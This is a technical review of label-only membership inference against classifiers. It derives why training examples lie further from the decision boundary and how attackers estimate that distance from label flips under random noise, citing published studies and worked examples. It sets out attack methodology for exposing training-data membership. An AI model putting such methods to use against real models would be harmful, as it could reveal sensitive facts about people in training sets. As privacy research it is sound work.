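# Distance to the decision boundary as a membership signal: estimating it from random noise, and how noise variance changes leakage

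## Membership inference when a model returns only labels

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was used to train a machine learning model. The attacker already has the record, such as a photograph or one patient's measurements, and can submit inputs to the trained model.

The models discussed here are classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might assign a scan of a handwritten digit to one of the classes 0 to 9. The owner trains a classifier on examples whose correct class, the true label, is known, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until most of its predictions on those examples are right. These examples are the training set. An example in the training set is a member, and any other example is a non-member. The classifier under attack is the target model.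 A trained classifier usually does better on its training set than on fresh examples from the same population, and when the difference is large, the model overfits.

According to *Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020), Homer and colleagues detected one person's presence in a complex mixture of DNA in 2008, and concluded that publishing only summary statistics about a collection of genomes does not protect the people in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues extended membership inference to classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They named overfitting as a common reason, though not the only one, that a model behaves differently on members of its training set.

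### Why membership alone can be sensitive

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients with given bodily measurements will react to a drug. An attacker who has a victim's measurements cannot learn from the prediction whether the victim has cancer. But every patient in the training set had cancer, so learning that the victim's record was there reveals the diagnosis. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same point with a study of patients with a rare disease. In both cases, people are in the dataset because they have the condition that the attacker wants to learn about. Researchers often experiment on datasets such as handwritten digits because they are public, but membership in those reveals almost nothing.

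Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that membership inference is much of a threat in practice. They argue that unless the training set covers a whole population, it might contain someone else with the same known attributes, so the victim can plausibly deny the inference. If the set does cover everybody, learning that someone is in it reveals nothing new. The argument is strong for coarse records such as age, sex and postcode, but weaker when a record is so detailed that only one person fits it. Jebreel and colleagues answer that attackers rarely know that much, so the danger depends on what an attacker could plausibly know in a given case. They also accept that revealing membership in a dataset with a sensitive context, such as an addiction treatment program, can itself violate someone's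 privacy.

### What the attacker sees and knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and internal parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, like most customers of an online service. Most classifiers compute a confidence score for each class, such as 0.97 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", and predict the class with the highest score. The outputs may include these scores, and early attacks relied on them because models tend to be more confident on members.

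Label-only access hides the model's confidence scores. An attacker who submits a picture gets back "cat", whether the score for that class was 0.97 or 0.51. This is the least that any usable classifier can return. The restriction is also realistic because, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out, an attacker may see only the actions that a larger system takes based on a prediction. Withholding the scores once seemed to be a defense in itself, and Rahimian and colleagues call it the "argmax defense". *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) still includes a label-only attack as the baseline with the least information.

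Attackers in this literature know more than the term "black-box" suggests. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task, the model's architecture and training procedure, and the example's true label, and also has other data from the same population. Knowing the true label is a natural assumption for a photograph of a cat, but a stronger one in the drug study, where the label is the victim's own reaction to the drug. An attacker who doesn't know the true label can instead use the label the model first returns, as in one of the attacks in Li and Zhang's *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020).

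The attacker uses the spare data to train shadow models, which imitate the target, a technique that Shokri and colleagues introduced. The attacker splits the data in two, trains a shadow model on one part in the way the owner presumably trained the target, and holds out the other part. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, they can run an attack on it, find the settings that best separate members from non-members, and apply those settings to the target. The procedure depends on the shadow model resembling the target, and Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms increase when the attacker's data differs from the target's.

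### The decision boundary and the distance to it

If a classifier takes two numbers as input, every possible input is a point on a plane. The model's predictions divide the plane into regions, with one or more for each class. The decision boundary is where the prediction changes from one class to another. The boundary distance of an example, written *d*, is the straight-line distance from the example to the nearest point on the boundary.

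Suppose the classifier predicts class A wherever $3x_1 + 4x_2 > 10$ and class B elsewhere, so that the border is a straight line. Take the point (4, 2), which lies in A. Moving it horizontally, one reaches the border after a shift of about 3.33. The shortest route runs at right angles to the border and has length

$$d = \frac{3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 2 - 10}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 2,$$

ending at (2.8, 0.4). The direction matters a great deal, and the attacker does not know in advance which direction is the short one. Real inputs make this harder. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and its borders are curved surfaces that nobody can draw. The definition carries over unchanged, with length measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes).

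If the model already misclassifies the example, Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance to zero, because the example doesn't need to be changed to get a wrong label. Some definitions instead use a negative number to record how far the example lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

Distance is useful to an attacker because members tend to lie further from the boundary than non-members. However, *XposedMIA* (2026) allows for cases in which non-members lie further away, and has the attacker first use examples of known membership to check which group is further.

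### The gap attack

A crude attack needs only one query. The attacker submits an example and calls it a member if and only if the returned label matches the true one. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues analyzed this attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and Choquette-Choo and colleagues named it the gap attack.

Its accuracy follows from two facts about the model. Let the attacker face members and non-members in equal numbers. The attacker is right about a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, which happens at the rate of the training accuracy. About a non-member the attacker is right whenever the model errs, which happens at a rate of one minus the test accuracy, the accuracy on fresh examples. The average of the two is

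$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} + (1-\text{acc}_{\text{test}})}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}}-\text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a model on half of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its test accuracy was 92%, 8 points below its training accuracy, so the gap attack on this model is right 1/2 + 0.08/2 = 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

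Yeom and colleagues prove a simpler version of the same result. They define the attacker's advantage as the share of members flagged as members minus the share of non-members flagged as members. With a loss of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, this advantage equals the model's generalization error, which is 0.08 here. An overfitted classifier therefore leaks membership information even when it returns only labels.

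The gap attack is therefore the baseline for every label-only method, and often a high one. Jebreel and colleagues collected the training and test accuracies of target models from the literature. They had both numbers for 37 combinations of attack and dataset, and in 27 of these the gap was more than 10 points, which gives an attacker more than 55% accuracy with a single query. One CIFAR-100 model (the same kind of photographs, in a hundred classes) had 99.9% training and 47.5% test accuracy, for which the formula gives an attack accuracy of 76.2%. High attack accuracy against such a model may therefore come mostly from the gap rather than from the design of the attack.

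### Why a better attack needs altered copies

For every 100 members and 100 non-members, the gap attack on the CIFAR-10 model flags all the members and 92 of the non-members. The attacker cannot tell which of these 192 examples are members because, as Li and Zhang point out, the attack cannot separate members from non-members when the model classifies both correctly. Submitting an example again does not help, since an ordinary trained classifier returns the same label for the same input. The attacker has to get any further information from the labels of other inputs.

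An attacker who sees only labels can estimate an example's distance to the decision boundary by querying the model on slightly altered copies of the example. If a copy gets a different label, the boundary crosses the straight line between the copy and the original, so the distance to the boundary is at most the size of the alteration. An unchanged label is weaker evidence, because the boundary may be close in another direction, so the attacker needs many copies. To use random noise, the attacker repeatedly adds independent random numbers to every feature and counts how often the label changes.

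In Li and Zhang's "transfer attack", the attacker submits other data of the same kind to the target, trains a local model on the returned labels, and uses that model to score the candidate. The attacker therefore never queries the target about the candidate or altered copies of it, but needs a large supply of similar data.

Three groups developed label-only attacks that go beyond the gap attack within a few months of each other in 2020, and they used noise to different degrees. Rahimian and colleagues based their whole method on it. They perturb each example repeatedly, with Gaussian noise for images and random flips for yes-or-no features, and use the counts of returned labels in place of the missing scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference the following year, used noise as a simple way to estimate distance, alongside a search algorithm that moves along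 the boundary towards the example. They also tested rotated and shifted copies of images. Li and Zhang's boundary attack uses only searches, although they sampled Gaussian noise in a separate analysis of how far members lie from the boundary.

### Measuring success

Most attacks give each example a score, such as an estimated boundary distance, and classify every example above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions when the two groups are equal in size, or (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

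Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. To avoid this, one can plot TPR against FPR across all thresholds and compute the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0. TPR at low FPR instead uses a strict threshold and gives the share of members that the attacker finds while wrongly flagging, for example, only one non-member in a thousand.

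Average measures of an attack's success can mislead. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same balanced accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first exposes anyone. The AUC can also mislead because more than half of it can come from thresholds at which the attacker would wrongly flag most non-members.

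Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members can also make an attack look more effective than it is. If only one candidate in ten is a member, the gap attack on the CIFAR-10 model flags every member and 92% of non-members, so only about 10.8% of the flagged examples are members, barely more than the 10% among all candidates. Jebreel and colleagues consider even one in ten a generous proportion of members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend the even split as realistic when an attacker knows that the victim took part in one of two medical studies but not which one.

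Recent work has largely moved to the stricter measure, TPR at low FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats it as primary and reports the AUC as a supplement. The label-only papers of 2020 predate this shift and relied mainly on balanced accuracy (Choquette-Choo and colleagues) or the AUC (the other two groups). Carlini and colleagues proposed the stricter standard in 2021 but left open whether label-only attacks could meet it.

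## Why training examples tend to lie further from the boundary

Members tend to lie further from the boundary because training adjusts the boundary to fit them, while non-members benefit only as far as they resemble members. One can calculate this effect exactly for linear classifiers, but the evidence for neural networks comes from partial theory and measurements.

### What one training step does

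With two classes, an example's true label *y* can be written as +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$, where *x* lists the example's features, *w* holds one weight per feature, $w\cdot x$ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and *b* is a constant. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying the score by *y* gives the true-class score, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

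Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, turns the true-class score into a confidence *p* in the true class:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Training lowers the loss, $-\ln p$, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single example, a step of size η replaces *w* with $w + \eta(1-p)\,y\,x$ and *b* with $b+\eta(1-p)\,y$.

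The new weights always raise the example's own true-class score, by $\eta(1-p)(\|x\|^2+1)$. They change the true-class score of another example $x'$ with label $y'$ by $\eta(1-p)\,y\,y'\,(x\cdot x'+1)$, which can be positive or negative. This change is usually much smaller in magnitude, because $x\cdot x'$ tends to be much smaller than $\|x\|^2$ when the examples are unrelated.

A higher score does not by itself mean a greater distance. Doubling *w* and *b* doubles every score and leaves the boundary where it was. But the step also turns the boundary away from the example. If *b* stays at zero, a small step increases the distance *d* by about

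$$\frac{\eta(1-p)}{\|w\|}\left(\|x\|^2-d^2\right).$$

The boundary then passes through the origin, so *d* cannot exceed the length of *x*, and the increase is never negative. In high dimensions *x* is usually much longer than *d*, so almost all of the push moves the boundary.

The factor $1-p$ makes the push strong for examples the model gets wrong or barely right, and weak for those it already classifies confidently. Training goes through the set many times, so each member gets its own push repeatedly, while a non-member is affected only by other examples' pushes.

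### Distance and confidence in logistic regression

The boundary of a linear classifier consists of the points where $w\cdot x+b=0$. The vector *w* stands at right angles to it, since any two points *u* and *v* on the boundary satisfy $w\cdot(u-v)=0$. The shortest route from *x* to the boundary therefore runs along *w*. Moving a length *t* in that direction changes the score by $t\|w\|$, so the score reaches zero after a length of

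$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

The calculation for the point (4, 2) in the previous section was one case of this formula.

If *q* is the confidence in the predicted class, then $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=|w\cdot x+b|$, and so

$$d=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The length of *w* is the same for every example, so ranking examples by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. With the same weights, a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a distance of 0.4, and a confidence of 0.99995 to a distance of 2. An attacker who can measure distance can therefore rank examples by confidence even if the model's owner withholds the scores.

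Choquette-Choo and colleagues make this argument for logistic regression and conjecture that it carries over to deep networks, because a network is almost linear close to the data. The conjecture cannot hold exactly, because the steepness of a network's score varies from place to place, so two examples with equal confidence may lie at different distances. Still, distance and confidence were about equally useful as signals. On a CIFAR-100 model trained on 30,000 images, the attack that used distance was 88.0% accurate and the attack that used all the confidence scores was 88.1% accurate. On a model trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the figures were 57.8% and 55.7%.

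### A classifier one can solve by hand

A simple classifier shows how much further members can lie from the boundary than non-members. Each example has 3,072 features, as many as a small color photograph, and takes the form $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$. The vector μ has length 2 and is the same for every example, and the noise in each feature is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The ideal boundary passes through the origin perpendicular to μ, and members and non-members would both lie at an average distance of 2 from it.

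The owner does not know μ and estimates it from *n* = 1,000 training examples by averaging:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The model then predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. An example's signed distance, which is negative if the model misclassifies it, is $y\,x\cdot w/\|w\|$.

Averaging 1,000 examples to get *w* leaves μ intact and reduces the variance of the noise in each feature to 1/1,000. Over 3,072 features, the squares of the remaining noise add up to about 3.07. The squared length of μ is 4, so the squared length of *w* is about 4 + 3.07 = 7.07, and its length is about 2.66.

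For a fresh example, the noise is independent of *w* and averages to zero, so the mean of $y\,x\cdot w$ is $\mu\cdot w$, about 4, and the mean distance is 4/2.66 ≈ 1.50. Individual distances have a standard deviation of 1 around this mean, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, including that of *w*.

For a member, one of the thousand terms in the average is the example itself:

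$$y_i\,x_i\cdot w=\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}(y_i x_i)\cdot(y_j x_j).$$

The sum over the other 999 examples has a mean of about 4, the same as for a fresh example. The self-term $\|x_i\|^2/n$ adds about (3,072 + 4)/1,000 ≈ 3.08, for a total of about 7.07. The mean distance is therefore 7.07/2.66 ≈ 2.66, again with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1.

The self-term is large because it adds up 3,072 squared noise values, none of them negative. For two different examples, the products of their noise values are both positive and negative, so they mostly cancel when summed. Each member contributes only a thousandth of *w*, but that thousandth matches the member's own noise in every feature.

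The model classifies 99.6% of members and 93.4% of fresh examples correctly, so the gap attack is right about 53% of the time. It amounts to a distance threshold at zero, which labels only the few misclassified examples as non-members. A threshold at 2.08, halfway between the two means, is right for about 72% of each group. It misjudges the rest because the means differ by only 1.16 and the standard deviation is 1. The AUC is about 0.79. If the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the distance attack finds fewer than 3% of members.

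The same calculation for other training-set sizes gives:

| Training examples | Mean distance, members | Mean distance, non-members | Accuracy of gap attack | Accuracy of best distance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.89 | 0.68 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.66 | 1.50 | 53% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 2.08 | 1.93 | 50.4% | 53% |

The extra distance of members is $(3{,}072/n)/\|w\|$, so it depends on the number of features per training example. With more data, each member has less influence on $w$, and both groups approach the ideal distance of 2, members from above and non-members from below.

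*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Jälkö and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar classifier, which compares an example with the estimated mean of each class. It considers a stronger attacker, who trains shadow models with and without each candidate to learn which scores to expect in either case. At a fixed false positive rate, this attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples per class, so ten times as many examples per class cut it by a factor of about 3.2. For a single threshold on distance, the table implies a steeper fall, from an advantage of about 44 points at 1,000 examples to about 6 at 10,000.

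Tobaben and colleagues also found a power law of this form in image classifiers adapted from large pre-trained networks. Extrapolating from it, they estimate that protecting the most vulnerable examples would take an extremely large dataset.

### Gradient descent and large margins

Owners usually train by gradient descent rather than averaging. They make many passes through the data, often long after the model classifies every training example correctly, and the boundary keeps moving during that time. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression when some straight boundary through the origin separates the two classes perfectly. They showed that the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest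 training example.

The factor $1-p$ shrinks exponentially as a confidently classified example's score grows. After enough steps, only the examples closest to the boundary still affect it noticeably, and they keep moving it until no other boundary direction would put them further away.

The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After *t* steps the shortfall is proportional to $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The process is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that popular variants with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, can lead to a different boundary.

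*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Many common networks without bias terms have this property. The margin is the smallest true-class score on the training set, and dividing it by the appropriate power of the length of the weight vector gives the normalized margin. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases as training continues.

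These theorems concern the smallest margin over the training set, so they imply little about any single member. In the linear case, after unlimited training, no member lies closer to the boundary than that margin, so any example in the strip within it must be a non-member. An example outside the strip may be a member or a non-member, because the theorems don't constrain where non-members lie.

For networks, the link between margin and distance is weaker still. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, stresses that the margin is a property of the weights, not a distance between inputs. Training may also stop at a solution that does not maximize the margin even locally, and the theory does not cover networks with shortcut connections between layers, which are common. Lyu and Li note that the distance is at least the normalized margin divided by the fastest rate at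 which the network's normalized output can change with its input. If that rate grows during training, the distance need not grow with the margin.

They also trained a network on handwritten digits far beyond the usual point. Between pass 38 and pass 10,000, the normalized margin grew about 21-fold. The smallest change to an image that altered its predicted label also grew, though at a different rate, for both training and test images. Longer training thus moved the boundary away from non-members too, and an attacker can use only the difference between the two groups.

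*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the opposite movement. During standard training, the boundary moved closer to both training and test images, even late on, when error rates were already low. The average distance stayed relatively high only under adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. The two results conflict on whether standard training increases distance in networks, and Vardi notes that gradient methods generally tend to find networks that small, well-chosen changes to the input can fool. Neither result rules out a membership signal. In the class-mean classifier, for example, members come closer to the boundary as the training set grows but still lie further out than non-members.

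Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, apply the margin theory to membership. They study networks with one hidden layer that have reached the kind of solution Lyu and Li describe, trained on data with so many features that any two examples are almost at right angles. They prove that, with high probability, every member then has a score of exactly the margin value, while a fresh example scores far lower. The network's output for an example is a weighted sum of its overlaps with all the training examples, and only a member's sum includes its overlap with itself, the same self-term as in the class-mean classifier.

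In the paper's standard examples, the theorem requires the number of training examples to be well below the square root of the number of features, which means well below about 55 examples for small color photographs. The effect also appeared outside these conditions in experiments with 20 training examples. The theory would require about 400 features there, but nearly all test points scored below the margin with 100 features, and about 80% did with 20. These training sets are still tiny, and the theorem is about scores, so it applies to distances only to the extent that higher scores correspond to greater distances.

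The same theory also gives a reason to doubt that a large distance means a strong trace in the model. In the limit, the weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples, and only examples exactly at the margin contribute. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses this result in a white-box attack. It calculates how much each candidate would have to contribute to reproduce the weights and flags the largest contributors. The members this attack detects most easily may be among those closest to the boundary, which an attacker relying on distance would take for non-members.

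### Distances measured in trained networks

Li and Zhang measured the difference on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic signs and a set of faces of 19 people. For each collection, they trained six networks of the same design on training sets of different sizes, which gave six levels of overfitting. The networks were small, with four convolutional layers (which detect local patterns) followed by two layers of 256 units. Each was trained for 200 passes over its training data. The comparisons used equal numbers of members and non-members.

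HopSkipJump, one of the two methods used to estimate distance, searches for the closest input with a different label, using up to 15,000 queries per example. It always ends at an input on the other side of the boundary, so its estimate cannot be less than the true distance. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the mean estimate was 1.0755 for members and 0.1102 for non-members, a ratio of nearly ten.

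That network is an extreme case, too inaccurate to deploy. The gap attack alone reached an AUC of 0.815 on it. For an attack that outputs only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, so training accuracy must have exceeded test accuracy by 63 percentage points. The network therefore misclassified at least 63% of test images.

Li and Zhang's other estimate was the certified radius, a lower bound on the distance. They computed it from the network's predictions on copies of the example with added Gaussian noise. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average radius was 0.1814 for members and 0.0909 for non-members. The ratio is only about two, perhaps because a lower bound can fall well short of the true distance, and by different amounts for different examples.

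Members had a larger average radius than non-members in 23 of the 24 networks. The difference varied widely. It almost vanished on the second most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, with 0.1036 for members and 0.1032 for non-members, although the less overfitted networks all showed clearer differences. The exception was the least overfitted face network, where the average was 0.0571 for members and 0.0607 for non-members.

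Li and Zhang say the difference grows with overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results broadly fit this, but the level of overfitting does not predict the result for a single network. They also report only average radii, and the two groups can overlap heavily even when their means clearly differ, as the class-mean classifier shows.

They also tested shadow models, trained on other images that the target had labeled. On the shadow model for the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the target's members had an average radius of 0.1819, against 0.0846 for non-members, although the shadow model was trained on neither group. The shadow model apparently copied the shape of the target's boundary through the labels alone, which explains how their transfer attack can work without submitting the candidate to the target.

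### Overfitting and the size of the training set

Networks show the same dependence on training-set size as the class-mean classifier. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on between 100 and 10,000 images, and every attack they tried, including the one based on distance, became steadily less accurate as the training set grew. They chose small training sets to match earlier work, which had almost exclusively studied heavily overfitted models, and left larger ones to future research. The same reservation applies to Li and Zhang's networks. Their distances are therefore weak evidence of how large the difference is in a model like the CIFAR-10 classifier of the previous section, which has 92% test accuracy and a gap of 8 points.

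Reducing overfitting by other means also weakened the signal. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues added shifted copies of the images to a training set of 2,500, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the distance attack became less accurate. The model was no safer overall, because it had also learned to recognize the shifted copies, so an attack that submitted shifted copies of the candidate became more accurate.

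In another experiment, they took a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a new last layer on the private images. The distance attack then did no better than the gap attack. A single linear layer has far fewer weights than a whole network, so it is less able to fit the peculiarities of each example. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the private images instead, test accuracy was higher, but the model also leaked more about its members.

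## How label changes under random noise reveal distance

If the decision boundary is flat, the share of an example's noisy copies that change label determines exactly how far the example is from the boundary. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so for them this share gives only an estimate of the distance.

### The flip rate at a flat boundary

The point (4, 2) from the first section is at a distance of 2 from the line $3x_1+4x_2=10$. Suppose an attacker adds independent Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, to its two features, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The label changes if the noisy copy lands on the other side of the line. Only the noise perpendicular to the line matters, because moving parallel to the line can't cross it. The perpendicular component towards the line is $-(0.6\,\varepsilon_1+0.8\,\varepsilon_2)$, so the label changes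 when this exceeds 2.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian, and its variance here is $(0.6^2+0.8^2)\,\sigma^2=\sigma^2$. The perpendicular component therefore has the same standard deviation as the noise in a single feature. This is true for any number of features, because the weights are the entries of a vector of length 1, so their squares add up to 1.

The remaining step uses the function Φ. For any number *t*, Φ(*t*) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16 and Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the corresponding *t*. The perpendicular component exceeds *d* with probability Φ(−*d*/σ), so the flip rate *r*, the share of noisy copies that the model labels differently from the true label, satisfies

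$$r=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(r).$$

For the point (4, 2), about 2.3% of noisy copies change label at σ = 1 and about 16% at σ = 2. Putting either rate into the second formula gives a distance of 2. If the model misclassifies the example without noise, more than half of the noisy copies have a wrong label, so Φ⁻¹(*r*) is positive and the distance is negative.

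In the class-mean classifier of the previous section, members lay at a mean distance of 2.66 from the decision boundary and non-members at 1.50. At σ = 1, noise flips the label of an example at distance 2.66 0.4% of the time and that of an example at distance 1.50 6.7% of the time, about 17 times as often. For a fixed σ, a lower flip rate always means a greater distance, so the attacker can rank examples by flip rate without calculating distances.

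### Why the number of features does not matter

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an input when the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the input. Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite this relationship between error rate and distance as the basis of their noise attack.

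The noisy copies lie much further from the original image than the boundary does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, and the noise changes all of them. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 0.01 each, or about 30.7, so its length is about 5.5. The sum varies little because it has so many terms, so nearly every copy lies about that far from the original. The boundary is more than 20 times closer, yet 99% of the copies do not cross it.

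This is possible because the noise spreads over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. The noise typically moves a copy by 0.1 in that direction, however many features there are. Extra features move the copy further from the original, but only parallel to the boundary. With three features, the same noise level and distance to the boundary would also give a 1% flip rate, although a typical copy would lie only 0.17 from the original.

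A noisy copy of an example with *m* features lies about $\sigma\sqrt m$ from the original. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that movement in a single random direction typically meets a flat boundary only after a distance of the order of $\sqrt m$ times *d*. The factor $\sqrt m$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and about 400 for the larger photographs in one of their examples. A single flipped copy is therefore almost useless for measuring the distance. In the example of Ford and colleagues, it would show only that the boundary is at most 5.5 away, when the true distance is 0.23. The attacker instead gets the distance from the proportion of copies that flip.

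### How well the formula fits neural networks

The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image sample the boundary about 5.5 away from the image, almost entirely to the side of the direction to the boundary's nearest point. The distance to the boundary is measured to that nearest point, which may be 0.23 away. The flip rate is therefore informative about the nearest point only if the boundary runs roughly straight between that point and the region the copies sample.

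Ford and colleagues checked this on five image classifiers. Three were trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training, one with noisy images and one with adversarial training. The other two were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one with ordinary training and one with noisy images. For each test image, they found the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the distance to it would be 2.33 times that σ. They then looked for the nearest misclassified input with projected gradient descent, which uses the model's gradients to move the image step by step towards an error while limiting the total change.

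Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained model deviated most, and its boundary was further away than its flip rates implied. The fit is good evidence that flip rates under noise track distance in networks, but it has limits for membership inference. The search can miss a closer error, so it can only overestimate the distance, and Ford and colleagues stopped it at a distance of 1. Their plot shows medians over groups of 50 images, which hides differences between single images, whereas an attacker has to judge images one at a time. They also used only test images, which are non-members, so the comparison doesn't show whether the formula fits members equally well.

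Fawzi and colleagues tested a related prediction by searching for the smallest change to an image that altered its label, using only a limited number of randomly chosen directions. For a flat boundary, restricting the search to 1% of all directions should make this change ten times as long as *d*. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the smallest change was on average 4 to 10% longer than predicted. Individual results varied more. For a network that classified handwritten digits, the standard deviation was 34% of the predicted length.

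### Two images where the prediction was off

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Each slice passed through a clean test image, a noisy copy that the model misclassified, and an error found by the gradient search, and was colored by predicted class. In the two slices they discuss in detail, the boundary looked almost straight, but the predicted distances were still inaccurate.

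The first image came from CIFAR-10, and some of its noisy copies were labeled "frog" at σ = 0.04. Ford and colleagues used the share of such copies to predict a distance of 0.081 to the frog region, but the search found an error at 0.159, almost twice as far. Their share and distance are not quite consistent. The share they report, 0.21%, gives a distance of 0.115, and 0.081 would need a share of 2.1%, though both distances are smaller than the one the search found.

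The second image came from ImageNet. At σ = 0.08, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and the search found an error at 0.189. A search that could end in any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the image's distance to the boundary is at most a tenth of the estimate from the poodle copies. A flat boundary at 0.024 would change the label of 38% of copies at this noise level, so unless the model labeled a very large share of them "indri", an estimate from noise would be far too high.

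The formula failed more thoroughly on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Training had made it robust to small changes in every pixel, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was right only 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the linearity assumption. The network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones. Anyone who judged the two models by noise alone would wrongly conclude that the adversarially trained one had the closer boundary.

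### What curvature does to the estimate

Even a slight curve can matter when the copies are far away. Suppose the boundary in the earlier case, with σ = 0.1 and *d* = 0.23, is part of a sphere with a radius of 100, more than 400 times the distance. If the boundary curves away from the example, it is $5.54^2/(2\cdot100)\approx0.15$ farther away at the copies' sideways distance of 5.54. A copy must then move about 0.39 towards the boundary to cross it, so the flip rate drops from 1% to about 0.006%, and the attacker estimates a distance of 0.39. If the boundary curves around the example by the same amount, a copy needs to move only 0.08, so about 21% of the copies flip and the attacker estimates a distance of 0.08.

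The estimate shifts by approximately $\sigma^2K/2$, where *K* is the sum of the boundary's curvatures in all the sideways directions, positive where the boundary curves away from the example and negative where it curves towards it. Thousands of tiny curvatures can add up to a large error or cancel out. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, which keeps the sum small. It also reports that curvature of one sign predominates, so the cancellation is incomplete.

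Fawzi and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt m$ relationship still holds for curved boundaries if the curvature multiplied by the distance is below a small constant divided by *m*, a condition that becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, require only that the boundary near the example lie between two parallel planes. The amount of noise the classifier tolerates is then still proportional to the distance, within constant factors whose range widens as the planes move apart.

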